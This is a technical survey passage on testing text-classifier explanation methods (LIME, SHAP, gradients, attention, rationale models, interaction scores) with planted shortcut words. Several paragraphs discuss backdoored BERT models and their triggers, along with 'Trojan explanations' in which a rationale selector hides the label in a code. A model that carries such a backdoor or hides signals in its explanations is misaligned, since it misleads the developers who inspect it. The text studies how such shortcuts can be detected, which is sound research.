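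The score is the recall of the two stain words among the top one to five words of an explanation. Sippy and colleagues report recall only as curves, without exact figures. They compared LIME, SHAP and a greedy removal method, and the greedy method was the best or among the best in most cases. This surprised them because the greedy method ignores combinations of words. It may have done well because removing either stain word breaks the rule, so the prediction for a flipped text should return to the original label straight away. The greedy method did badly on decision trees, as it had for Ribeiro and colleagues, and SHAP did badly on gradient-boosted trees. The three methods did not differ significantly on logistic regression.

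Bastings and colleagues criticise Data Staining for including only one kind of neural network, testing no gradient-based methods and using only single-token shortcuts. The first two points are fair, but the third is wrong about the published results, which all come from two-word stains. Sippy and colleagues did try single words, but found no significant differences between the methods. This is expected if all of them can easily find a single word, and it fits LIME's near-perfect scores on BERT and the LSTM. With two-token rules, LIME's precision on BERT falls as low as 0.59 even with 3,000 copies.

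A more serious weakness of Data Staining is that it uses ordinary words, which tend to occur together. If "cotton" almost always appeared next to "candy", a model could follow a stain on "candy" by using "cotton", and a faithful method would score lower for showing this. Sippy and colleagues argue that the problem affects all methods equally on average, so they use the scores only to compare methods. Made-up words such as "zeroa", placed at random, don't tend to occur with particular other words.

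### The cost of a score

LIME runs the model once per perturbed copy of the text, usually 1,000 to 5,000 times. Grad-L2 needs one run and one backward pass to compute the gradient, which together take about as much compute as three runs. LIME with 1,000 copies therefore takes over 300 times as much compute, although many copies can run in parallel. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME with 5,000 copies took under three seconds for a random forest on a laptop, but about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image classifier.

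On BERT, the extra computation brings no benefit for this rule, since Grad-L2 already finds the planted token almost every time. It can be worthwhile on the LSTM, where LIME with just 100 copies had a precision of 0.93 on Toxicity, compared with 0.37 for Grad-L2. However, Gradient times Input had perfect precision there and took as little computation as Grad-L2. LIME is also an option when a developer can query a model but can't access its parameters, and so can't compute gradients. At 1,000 copies per text, highlights for 500 texts would take half a million queries.

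## Do attention weights and extracted rationales point to planted words?

Attention weights do not reliably point to planted words. LSTM classifiers that needed the planted words to classify accurately usually gave them only slightly more attention than chance. Rationale models, which select a few words and classify the text from those words alone, did much better, though they sometimes selected useless words that looked like the planted ones.

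Researchers were already arguing about whether attention explains predictions before anyone tested it with planted words. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the attention weights in LSTM classifiers agreed only modestly with gradients, and that very different weights often gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative film review, moving the model's attention from "waste" to "was" left the predicted score at 0.01. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that such weights are artificial, since a model learns its attention together with its other parameters. They managed to train whole models that copied the original predictions with different attention, but the new weights were much less useful to a simpler classifier that looks at each word separately. On IMDB, that classifier had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with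 a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation of a prediction, but that researchers shouldn't expect it to provide the one true explanation.

Both sides used ordinary datasets, so neither knew which words the models had relied on.

### Planting a label in "a" and "the"

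Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones, so that only the articles predicted the label. For example, "the beer has a thick head and an odd smell" would become "the beer has the thick head and the odd smell" if its new label was positive.

Their classifier closely follows the one Wiegreffe and Pinter used. A bidirectional LSTM reads the review and produces a state $h_i$ for each word, a list of 400 numbers. The attention layer compares each state with a learned vector $q$, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and averages the states:

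$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)}, \qquad k_i = \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad h = \sum_i a_i h_i$$

A final linear layer computes the prediction from $h$. Each word has only one attention weight, so we don't have to choose between attention matrices.

The model was over 97% accurate, yet the articles received only 8.6% of its attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. In the reviews that Zhou and colleagues plotted, the articles either didn't stand out or stood out only from the words next to them.

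In a harder version, Zhou and colleagues split each review at its midpoint and set the articles in only one half according to the label. For the other half, they picked "a" or "the" at random and used it throughout. A model has to use the predictive articles and ignore the same words in the other half.

The table covers 11 accurate training runs of each of the three models. It compares each group's share of the words with its mean share of attention, and the last column gives the standard deviation across runs in percentage points:

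| Where the articles predict the label | Group of words | Share of words | Mean share of attention | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | Predictive articles | 7.9% | 10.3% | 2.4 |
| Whole review | All other words | 92.1% | 89.7% | 2.4 |
| First half only | Predictive articles | 4.1% | 15.9% | 25.7 |
| First half only | Other articles | 3.8% | 5.9% | 4.0 |
| First half only | All other words | 92.1% | 78.2% | 24.7 |
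| Second half only | Predictive articles | 3.8% | 12.0% | 8.4 |
| Second half only | Other articles | 4.1% | 12.6% | 9.3 |
| Second half only | All other words | 92.1% | 75.4% | 16.7 |

When the articles in the whole review predict the label, the runs agree fairly well. The articles get slightly more than their share of attention. With 11 runs, the difference is probably not due to chance, but it is far too small to help someone reading highlights.

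The first-half models are much less consistent across runs. In the first run, the model put essentially all its attention on the predictive articles. If that share was about 95%, the other ten runs must have averaged about 8% to produce the reported mean of 15.9%, and these figures would also give a standard deviation close to the reported one. The mean would then describe none of the runs. A researcher who trained the model once could have concluded that attention is almost perfectly faithful or that it is nearly useless, depending on the random starting values.

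Wiegreffe and Pinter had already recommended checking for this kind of variation. They trained eight models from different starting values and found that attention was surprisingly stable on film-review sentences but fairly arbitrary for one class of hospital records. Such differences are hard to interpret on ordinary data, because two equally accurate models may rely on different words. The beer models all had to get the label from the same articles, so at least some of their differences in attention don't reflect differences in the words they need.

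The second-half models gave both kinds of article about three times their share of attention. A developer could learn from this that articles matter, but would probably conclude that the ones in the first half matter too.

### Why attention can miss the important word

Attention weights apply to the LSTM's states, and the state for one word can hold information about others. In "the beer has the thick head", the forward LSTM processes "the" before "beer", so the state for "beer" can hold information about the article. The backward LSTM can also pass information about later articles to earlier words. The model can therefore put its attention on "beer" and still use the article.

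The gradient makes the difference visible. Let $\theta$ be the final layer's weights for the predicted class. With the attention weights held fixed, the gradient for word $t$ is

$$\nabla_{x_t} f = \sum_s a_s \left(\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} \theta$$

The sum runs over every position $s$ whose state depends on word $t$. An article can therefore have a large gradient even if its own weight $a_t$ is close to zero. The attention weight applies only at the last step, after the LSTM has mixed the words together. This may be why gradient methods could find "zeroa" in an LSTM that also had an attention layer.

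Zhou and colleagues did not test whether their model carried information about the articles to other positions. One could test this by training a small classifier to predict the label from the states of the other words. If the classifier succeeded, those states would contain information about the label, and it would make sense for the model to attend to them.

Jain and Wallace provide some indirect evidence that mixing between positions weakens the link between attention and words. Besides an LSTM, they tested a simpler model in which each state depends on only one word. The sum above then has a single term, which contains $a_t$, so attention weights have more effect on how much each word counts. They measured agreement between attention and gradients with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. On film reviews, $\tau$ was about 0.4 for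 the LSTM and 0.65 to 0.7 for the simpler model. Scores from leaving out one word at a time also agreed better with attention in the simpler model. These results don't show that mixing caused the low scores on the beer reviews.

Another possible cause is that the contribution of the word at position $i$ to the logit, $a_i\,(\theta \cdot h_i)$, depends on $\theta \cdot h_i$ as well as on the attention weight $a_i$. Suppose the articles together get 8% of the attention and each has $\theta \cdot h_i = 50$, while this product is zero for every other word. The articles then contribute $0.08 \times 50 = 4$ to the logit, enough for a probability of 98%. Even equal weights on all words could give the right answer, so training may have done little to move attention towards the articles.

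Wiegreffe and Pinter check whether a task needs attention by training a second model with equal attention weights. On film-review sentences, the F1 score fell only from 0.831 to 0.822, and on one set of news articles from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped the news datasets from their later experiments because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Zhou and colleagues report no model with equal weights, so a defender of attention could argue that the beer reviews were not a fair test.

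Accepting the objection would excuse attention's results in this experiment but make attention less useful in practice, because a developer would have to train an extra model to find out whether the highlights mean anything, and might then have to discard them. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful scores for input tokens should prefer attention to the many salience methods designed to produce them. For an LSTM and a single planted word, Gradient times Input already has nearly perfect precision and takes little computation.

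### Rationale models

The part of a rationale model that picks the words is called the selector, and the words it picks are the rationale.

The selector is hard to train because marking a word is a yes-or-no choice, which has no gradient. Zhou and colleagues tested two solutions. The reinforcement-learning model tries random selections and makes the successful ones more likely. The continuous-relaxation model replaces each yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1, so it can be trained with gradients in the ordinary way.

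Both models usually also penalise selections that are long or broken up. Zhou and colleagues dropped the penalty on broken-up selections, because articles are scattered through a review. In place of the length penalty, they used one that grows as the share of selected words moves away from a target:

$$\lambda \left| \frac{\text{words selected in the batch}}{\text{words in the batch}} - \text{target share} \right|$$

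A batch is the group of reviews the model processes in one training step. The selector can therefore take more words from a review with many articles and fewer from one with few. This penalty also made training much more stable, especially for the reinforcement-learning model.

Zhou and colleagues tested reviews with predictive articles throughout, using five target shares between 7% and 15% for each type of model. All ten models were over 97% accurate, and nine of them selected words almost as well as their target share allowed. The exception was the continuous-relaxation model with a target of 7%, which tended to select the first few words of every review. It was still accurate, probably because the opening words often included an article and all the articles in a review were the same. A reader could not tell from the model's accuracy that most of the words in its rationales were irrelevant.

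When only half of the articles were predictive, almost all the words the models selected were articles. But the models, especially the reinforcement-learning one, missed some predictive articles and selected useless ones instead. In one review that Zhou and colleagues show, the continuous-relaxation model selected only predictive articles, while the reinforcement-learning model also selected useless ones. The researchers suggest that the reinforcement-learning model may have done worse because its training method is known to be difficult.

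Some of these mistakes were unavoidable because the predictive articles made up about 4% of the words, while the target shares were 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. At 9%, the best possible precision was about 46% in the first-half data and 42% in the second-half data. But precision was well below what was possible, so the target shares don't explain all the errors.

Selecting a useless article is arguably worse than selecting "beer" or "head". A reader would probably dismiss "beer" as noise, but a highlighted "the" in the wrong half suggests that the model uses articles everywhere. It would be hard to tell from such highlights that articles are useful only in one half.

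### What the selector guarantees

The classifier in a rationale model receives only the words the selector keeps, so an omitted article can't affect it through the state of a neighbouring word, as it could in an LSTM with attention. This could be why the rationale models did so much better on the same kind of data, although they are also trained differently.

But the classifier doesn't have to use every word it receives. If the selector passes it six articles and two are enough to determine the label, the classifier can ignore the other four, and the rationale won't show which two it used. Zhou and colleagues suggest pruning the rationales afterwards to remove the unused words.

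A selector reads the whole review, so it could also use its choice of words as a code. For example, it could mark a comma whenever the review contains "the" and a full stop whenever it contains "a". The classifier could learn the code and predict every label correctly from punctuation. The rationale would accurately show what the classifier received, but not the articles that decided the label. Zhou and colleagues mention that other researchers have raised concerns about such "Trojan explanations", but they did not identify the problem in their own experiments.

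A rationale model also can't explain an existing classifier. The developer has to train a new model, which may learn different shortcuts. They also have to choose how many words the model should select, but they won't know the right number when searching for an unknown shortcut.

### Attention in transformers

The beer experiments used a model with one attention weight per word. A transformer has many tables of attention weights, each produced by a component called a head. Madsen and colleagues left attention out of their tests of RoBERTa, a transformer, because there is no single way to turn these tables into importance scores.

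Some evidence comes from security research on backdoored models, which are deliberately trained to change their prediction when a planted trigger appears. The trigger is much like a planted shortcut. Wang's course project, *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024), compared 95 backdoored BERT models for film reviews with 94 normal ones. In 90 of the backdoored models, at least one attention head had most tokens giving their largest weight to the trigger. None of the normal models had such a head. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that attention in backdoored BERT models concentrates on the trigger, but the effect varies widely between heads and is strong in only a few.

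These results show that BERT's attention often contains information about the trigger, but not that a developer could find it. Wang used the known trigger to identify the relevant heads. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have to pick them out from many others, and concentrated attention alone would not be enough to reveal a shortcut, because every model Wang examined also had heads that focused on punctuation or BERT's special markers.

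Attention to a word also doesn't prove that the model relies on it. Wang looked at attention heads that normally focus on words such as "brilliant" and inserted triggers into the sentences. In 80 of the 89 backdoored models with such heads, some of the heads switched to the trigger. The same happened in 45 of 88 normal models, which had never learned to use the trigger, although the switch occurred in fewer sentences and the attention weights were smaller (0.21 on average, against 0.69 in the backdoored models).

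Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on newer models in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They gave five language models questions and passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. One passage puts the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If a model answers "Ankara" where it would otherwise have said "Newport", it must have used the passage, and a good explanation should highlight "Ankara".

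Sun and colleagues found that ordinary attention scores and Integrated Gradients performed poorly in most of the situations they tested. The best method in every situation also used attention, but only from heads that earlier analysis had identified as important for using the passage. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* likewise selects relevant heads before scoring tokens. Choosing heads seems to help, but even Sun and colleagues' best method became less accurate as the passages got longer. When there were two passages, both attention methods favoured the earlier one, while Integrated Gradients and a method that masks one token at a time favoured the later one. The task was question answering, so the results may not carry over to text classifiers.

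Another approach is to learn how to combine the heads. *Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a small network to turn BERT's attention patterns into token scores that match the words people marked as important. This could make the highlights more plausible, but people would be unlikely to mark "the" as a reason for calling a beer good, so a network trained on their choices might learn to give this kind of shortcut a low score.

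## Why are shortcuts made of several tokens or of word order harder to find?

When a label depends on two planted tokens, most methods find one and often miss the other. Bastings and colleagues measured this with two rules. In the token-in-context rule, "zeroa" and "onea" count only alongside "contoken". In the ordered-pair rule, whichever of the two tokens comes first determines the label. The table gives precision, with mean rank in brackets, so a perfect result is 1.00 (2). LIME uses 3,000 copies and the unknown-word token. Integrated Gradients uses logits and 100 steps, with a zero baseline on the LSTM and the mask token on BERT.

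| Model | Method | SST2, context | SST2, order | IMDB, context | IMDB, order | Toxicity, context | Toxicity, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Grad-L2 | 0.50 (11) | 0.51 (15) | 0.50 (22) | 0.52 (50) | 0.54 (26) | 0.56 (13) |
| LSTM | Gradient times Input | 0.76 (8) | 0.92 (3) | 0.35 (212) | 0.81 (24) | 0.68 (16) | 0.88 (5) |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 0.72 (11) | 0.83 (6) | 0.67 (118) | 0.80 (97) | 0.95 (3) | 0.95 (3) |
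| LSTM | LIME | 0.84 (6) | 0.85 (4) | 0.66 (82) | 0.80 (40) | 0.85 (8) | 0.66 (33) |
| LSTM | Random ranking | 0.10 (16) | 0.10 (17) | 0.01 (161) | 0.01 (162) | 0.07 (36) | 0.06 (36) |
| BERT | Grad-L2 | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (2) | 0.87 (2) | 0.96 (2) | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (2) |
| BERT | Gradient times Input | 0.58 (17) | 0.31 (24) | 0.35 (214) | 0.50 (189) | 0.43 (88) | 0.47 (69) |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 0.58 (13) | 0.71 (6) | 0.62 (110) | 0.61 (82) | 0.50 (63) | 0.47 (40) |
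| BERT | LIME | 0.88 (7) | 0.77 (5) | 0.77 (97) | 0.71 (56) | 0.59 (77) | 0.78 (21) |

On the LSTM, Gradient times Input finds every planted token when the shortcut is a single token, but its precision drops to 0.35 for the token-in-context rule on IMDB, where its mean rank is worse than that of a random ranking. Grad-L2 on BERT is the exception to the general decline. Its lowest precision is 0.87, and the mean rank in that case still rounds to 2. If it misses one token at a time, the missed token ranks no lower than fourth on average, so a developer would probably see it.

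The ordered-pair rule isn't consistently harder to find than the token-in-context rule. For example, Gradient times Input on the LSTM does better with ordered pairs on all three datasets. But precision only measures whether both tokens rank at the top, and a developer who sees them there may still not realise that their order matters.

### How methods divide the credit for a pair

The simplest rule that needs two tokens is $f = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is missing. The output is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. For a text with both tokens, the methods give these scores:

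| Method | Calculation for token $a$ | Score of each token |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token | $f(1,1) - f(0,1)$ | 1 |
| Gradient times Input | $b \cdot a$ | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline $(0,0)$ | $\int_0^1 t\,dt$ | ½ |
| Shapley value | average of 0 and 1 | ½ |
| Linear fit on balanced random masks | ½ − 0 | ½ |

Integrated Gradients raises $a$ and $b$ together from 0 to 1. The slope for $a$ equals $b$, which averages one half along the way. For the Shapley value, the first token adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each token comes first in half of the orders, so each gets one half. The linear fit keeps each token in a random half of the copies. The output is 1 in half of the copies that contain $a$ and 0 in all the others, so the weight of $a$ is also one half.

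LIME removes words by a different scheme, but it also halves the score. Mardaoui and Garreau derive LIME's coefficients for a model that outputs 1 only if $p$ particular words are all present. For long texts and a wide kernel, the coefficient of a needed word exceeds that of any other word by about

$$6\left(\frac{1}{p+1} - \frac{1}{p+2}\right) = \frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

LIME's weight is 1 for a one-word shortcut, 0.5 for each word of a two-word shortcut and 0.2 for each word of a four-word shortcut. A four-word shortcut such as "3 out of 10" would therefore be much fainter in LIME's highlights than a single word with the same effect on the prediction.

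The need for two tokens doesn't explain the failures by itself. Under $f = ab$, every method in the table gives irrelevant words a score of zero, so the two planted tokens always rank first and second, even when their scores are small.

### Competition, noise and length

A halved score matters more when ordinary words also affect the output. Take the review "a dull contoken and zeroa slow movie", with label 0. Suppose the model gives label 0 a probability of 0.99 if both planted tokens are present. Otherwise, it gives 0.95 if "dull" or "slow" remains and 0.50 if neither does. A linear fit on balanced random masks gives these coefficients, compared with a single-token rule in which "zeroa" is enough:

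| Rule | Each planted token | "dull" and "slow", each |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Token in context | 0.08 | 0.17 |

With the single-token rule, "zeroa" ranks first. With the token-in-context rule, both planted tokens rank below the opinion words "dull" and "slow". This rule determines the output in a quarter of the copies instead of half, so the opinion words can affect the output in more of them.

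This can happen only when the review agrees with the planted label. If the words were "charming" and "fun", the planted tokens would get 0.41 each and the opinion words −0.17. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results on their second test set, where the review never agrees with the planted label, so competition probably explains only some of the failures.

Sampling noise matters when LIME makes few copies. Under $f = ab$ with balanced masks, the presence of a planted token has a correlation of 0.58 with the output, compared with 0.21 in the "dull" review. With 100 copies of an IMDB review, an irrelevant word can reach a correlation of about 0.3 by chance, so noise could easily hide the pair in a review that agrees with the label.

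For ordered pairs on IMDB with BERT, LIME's precision rises from 0.44 with 100 perturbed copies to 0.70 with 1,000, but only to 0.71 with 3,000. Since tripling the copies hardly helps, sampling noise can't be the main reason for the remaining errors.

Text length doesn't fully explain the difficulty either. Most methods do worse on IMDB than on SST2, but LIME's lowest precision on BERT, 0.59, is for the token-in-context rule on Toxicity, where the comments are much shorter than IMDB reviews.

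### Saturation and wrong signs

Another possible cause is that the model's output is flat with respect to one of the two tokens. An LSTM controls its memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much information passes through. Suppose "contoken" opens a gate for "zeroa". Write $c$ and $z$ for the presence of the two tokens and let

$$f = z \cdot \sigma(8c - 4)$$

The gate is at 0.02 without "contoken" and at 0.98 with it. Removing either token removes nearly all of the output. But a gate that is almost fully open hardly responds to small changes, so the slope for $c$ is only 0.14, while the slope for $z$ is 0.98. Gradient times Input gives the tokens these same scores. Integrated Gradients starts with the gate closed and follows it as it opens, so it gives "contoken" 0.48 and "zeroa" 0.50.

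This would explain why Grad-L2 on the LSTM nearly always has a precision close to 0.5, and why Integrated Gradients does better than Grad-L2 on all three datasets. On Toxicity with the token-in-context rule, Integrated Gradients scores 0.95 and Grad-L2 scores 0.54. The explanation is untested, since nobody has examined the gates of these models.

Saturation can't explain a mean rank of 212, though. IMDB reviews average about 240 tokens, so if Gradient times Input gave "contoken" a score near zero, it would rank near the middle on average. A mean rank of 212 implies that one of the planted tokens usually has a strongly negative score. Grad-L2, which ignores signs, has a mean rank of 22 on the same model and texts. The gradient therefore contains evidence of both tokens, but the signed ranking puts one of them near the bottom.

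LIME seems to have a similar problem on BERT. For the token-in-context rule on IMDB, its precision is 0.77 and its mean rank is 97. If one planted token is always in the top two, the other is also there in 54% of reviews and at about position 208 on average in the rest. These reviews average at least 243 tokens, so the missed token tends to be near the bottom.

A needed token can get a negative score if it also has a small effect of its own. In the "dull" review, the average probability of label 0 is 0.84 in the copies with neither planted token. If adding only "contoken" lowered that average to 0.64, the token's coefficient would drop from 0.08 to −0.02, ranking it below every neutral word even though the model needs it to apply the rule. This is only one way to get a negative score, and the published averages don't show whether it happened.

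### Did the models need both tokens?

All of this assumes that the models learned to use both tokens, which the accuracy checks don't prove. Every text in the token-in-context test set contains "contoken", so a model that ignored it and relied on "zeroa" and "onea" would also score 100%. A faithful method would then rank "contoken" below words like "charming", and a precision of 0.5 could be the correct result.

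The ordered-pair rule has the same gap, since a model that looked only for the first special token would also pass the test.

This objection comes from analysing the design, not from an experiment that showed a model ignoring a token. The decoys, which contain only one of the two tokens, partly answer it, because training on them should discourage such simpler rules. But Bastings and colleagues don't say how many decoys they added or how accurately the models classified them. Neither the synthetic test sets nor the original ones contain decoys, so a model that misclassified decoys could still have passed both checks.

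The salience scores are better evidence that "contoken" matters to the model. If a method has a precision of $p$ for two tokens, each token must be in the top two in at least $2p - 1$ of the texts, because the other can be there in at most all of them. Grad-L2 had a precision of 0.99 on BERT for both SST2 and Toxicity, so it ranked "contoken" in the top two in at least 98% of the texts in each dataset. An irrelevant token would be unlikely to rank so high so consistently.

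For the LSTM on Toxicity, LIME has a precision of 0.96 when it erases words, and Integrated Gradients has 0.95, so both find "contoken" in at least 90% of the comments. Since LIME uses only changes in the output, the LSTM's output must depend on "contoken", and Grad-L2's precision of 0.54 on the same model is a failure of the method. On SST2, Integrated Gradients with the unknown-word token has a precision of 0.87 on the LSTM, which puts "contoken" in the top two in at least 74% of sentences.

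BERT on Toxicity is a less certain case. Grad-L2 has a precision of 0.99, but LIME has only 0.59 and Integrated Gradients 0.50. "Contoken" is new to BERT, and if its embedding is unusually short, Grad-L2 could overstate its importance. LIME's mean rank of 77 for "contoken" is some evidence that the token does affect BERT. The comments average at least 92 tokens, and unless they are much longer than that, a token that had no effect on BERT would on average rank much closer to the top than 77th. However, this argument relies on averages.

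Deleting "contoken" from every synthetic text would show whether a model had learned the full rule. If it had, its predictions should return to the original labels, and a BERT model on SST2 should be right about 93% of the time, as it is on ordinary sentences. A model that ignored "contoken" would keep following "zeroa" and "onea" and would match the original labels only about half the time. The same test would work for ordered pairs, with either token deleted.

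### Why highlights don't show order

Suppose a review contains "zeroa" and then "onea". One model gives it label 0 because both words are present. Another gives it label 0 because "zeroa" comes first. If the rest of the review is neutral, the two models might give label 0 these probabilities:

| Change to the review | Both words needed | Order needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Remove "zeroa" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
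| Remove "onea" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Remove both | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Swap them | 0.99 | 0.01 |

LIME, SHAP and other methods that remove words make only the first four comparisons, so they give both models the same scores. They also give the same scores when they explain why a text with "onea" before "zeroa" gets the label 1. The highlights can show that both words matter, but not that their order does. A developer could still work this out by comparing several highlighted texts with different labels.

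Swapping the two words tells the models apart, because the probability of label 0 stays the same in the first and drops by 0.98 in the second. Trying every swap in a review of 242 tokens would take 29,161 runs, but a developer who already suspects two words needs only one run per review. Since swapping ordinary words can make a sentence ungrammatical, it would be sensible to compare the result with those of swapping other words in the same review.

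*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into a salience method. It gives an example in which Shapley values miss every important item because of the order. Someone draws items from a pile, and each hat is worth 3 points, but only if it comes after a bag. A sequence of three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves, in that order, is worth 0 points. Removing items doesn't put a hat after the bag, so every Shapley value is zero. Moving the bag to the front would make the sequence worth 9 points.

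OrdShap moves tokens as well as removing them. For each token and each position, it calculates the average change in the output from adding the token at that position, while the other tokens are in random order and some are missing. Let the output be 1 if "zeroa" comes before "onea", −1 if it comes after, and 0 if either is missing. In a text of $d$ tokens, the OrdShap score for "zeroa" at position $\ell$ works out at

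$$\gamma_{\text{zeroa},\ell} = \frac{d + 1 - 2\ell}{2(d-1)}$$

The score falls from ½ at the start of the text to −½ at the end. For "onea", it rises from −½ to ½. OrdShap summarises these scores by their average over all positions and their slope. The average is zero for both planted tokens, so looking only at averages would miss them. In a text of ten tokens, the slopes are −1/9 and 1/9, while an irrelevant word has a slope of zero. The slopes show that a token's position matters, but not which other token that position is relative to.

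Hill and colleagues didn't test OrdShap on planted ordered pairs. In one of their tests, some tokens in sequences of ten had a value that depended on their position, and OrdShap separated the effects of value and position, which the existing methods could not do. They also shuffled whole sentences in IMDB reviews and found that the predictions of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, barely changed. A real classifier may therefore have no rule about sentence order for OrdShap to find, though it could still depend on word order within a phrase such as "3 out of 10".

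### Methods that score pairs

Instead of scoring each token separately, some methods score pairs. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) argues that single-token scores reveal little of a network's logic, and that negation, for example, should appear as an interaction between the negating word and the word it modifies. The basic measure of an interaction is

$$I_{ab} = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

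The pair score is 1 for $f = ab$, 0 for $f = a + b$, where each token contributes independently, and −1 when either token is enough to make the output 1. It can therefore distinguish tokens that work together from tokens that work separately. It can't distinguish one word order from another, because the calculation uses only the first four rows of the swap table.

Bastings and colleagues left out interaction methods and name this as a gap in their study. They mention Integrated Directional Gradients, which extends Integrated Gradients to groups of words. Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021) tested it on negations and conjunctions in ordinary text, but nobody appears to have published a test of it on planted pairs.

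Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) ran the closest test of other interaction methods in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*. They trained small LSTMs on artificial languages with known rules. In the simplest language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same, whatever follows. They made invalid strings by changing one of those two symbols. A model that ignored either symbol could not classify these strings perfectly, so the models' 100% accuracy is good evidence that they used both symbols. The planted-token tests lack a comparable check.

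Jumelet and Zuidema then measured how highly each method ranked the interaction between the first two symbols. A score of 1 is perfect, and a random ranking gets about 0.5. The results depend heavily on what replaces a removed symbol:

| Method | Zero vector | Symbols from valid strings | Symbols from invalid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
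| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Group ablation removes two symbols together and measures the change in the output. Archipelago instead keeps only the two symbols. The two Shapley methods average over different combinations of the other symbols. Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice, the second time to the scores from the first, to measure how much one symbol affects another's contribution.

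Group ablation would also fail to distinguish a planted pair that follows $f = ab$ from a pair that contains only one of the planted tokens. Removing "contoken" and "zeroa" lowers the output by 1, but so does removing "contoken" and "movie". Archipelago would distinguish the two pairs, because the output stays at 0 when only "contoken" and "movie" are present.

Archipelago and Integrated Hessians each scored perfectly on the simple language with one of the three replacements, so Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that both methods consistently fail to find the correct interactions is too strong for that language. It is fairer for their second language, which consists of correctly nested brackets. On that language, Archipelago never scored above 0.55 and Integrated Hessians never above 0.84, while both Shapley methods reached about 1.00 when each bracket was replaced by one of the other type.

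A replacement that works well for one task may work poorly for another. With zero vectors, the Shapley interaction index scored only 0.56 on the nested brackets, but zero vectors gave some of the best results in a test on English sentences with RoBERTa. That test compared the interactions with the sentences' grammatical structure, which the model may not have used, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the method was wrong.

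Most other tests of interaction methods use either a known formula or ordinary text. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020), which introduced Archipelago, tested it on functions of 40 binary inputs that, like $f = ab$, require particular inputs to occur together. These functions have a known answer, but they aren't trained classifiers. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) warns that keeping only a few tokens can produce a nonsensical input for a complex task. The same could happen if Archipelago reduced an IMDB review to "contoken zeroa", because the model never saw such a text in training.

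With ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a method has discovered a real pattern or made an error. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which introduced Integrated Hessians, reports that "beautifully observed" was a strongly positive interaction in a sentiment classifier. But "a good" was negative and "this english" was positive, and the researchers could only speculate that the data favoured English films.

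Long texts make the search harder because the number of possible token pairs grows with the square of the length. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) reduces the work by splitting a text into consecutive spans and considering only nearby spans when it estimates their interaction. This suits phrases better than planted tokens, which can be up to 50 tokens apart in the data of Bastings and colleagues.

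Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, handle about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions matter. They illustrate the need for this with "Her acting never fails to impress", where single-word methods give "never" and "fails" positive scores but don't show that the two words form a double negative. SPEX removes carefully chosen sets of words and uses the outputs to find the terms of a Fourier transform, which writes the model as a sum of simple yes-or-no patterns. The planted pair needs only four such terms:

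$$ab = \tfrac14\left[1 - (-1)^a - (-1)^b + (-1)^{a+b}\right]$$

In principle, a planted pair is an easy case for SPEX. With the settings that Kang and colleagues used, and a base-2 logarithm in their formula for the number of samples, SPEX would need about 30,000 model runs for a review of 240 tokens, ten times as many as LIME with 3,000 copies. They tested SPEX on film reviews and question answering, but report no test on planted pairs. For one of the question-answering datasets, they compared the interactions SPEX found with sentences that people had marked as relevant. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that these annotations are flat lists, which don't record how the marked items combine. A planted pair would provide that information.

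## What changes when the shortcut is an ordinary word that predicts the label only some of the time?

An ordinary word can be as easy to find as an invented one if it decides the label on its own. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* gives the example of a backdoored model triggered by the word "entirely". When added to a review, "entirely" replaces "brilliant" as the word with the highest importance score.

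When a word predicts the label only some of the time, it is much less clear how high a salience method should rank it. For example, a model may link an actor's name with good reviews but still base its prediction partly on the rest of the review.

### Actors' names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens plant actors' names in IMDB reviews to make a dataset called ActorCorr. They use a name-recognition program to find the actors in each review, so that they can replace one actor with another of the same gender. They keep only two sentences per review, around a name where possible. In the training data, one "Good" actor, such as Morgan Freeman, appears in positive reviews and one "Bad" actor, such as Adam Sandler, appears in negative ones. They chose the actors arbitrarily.

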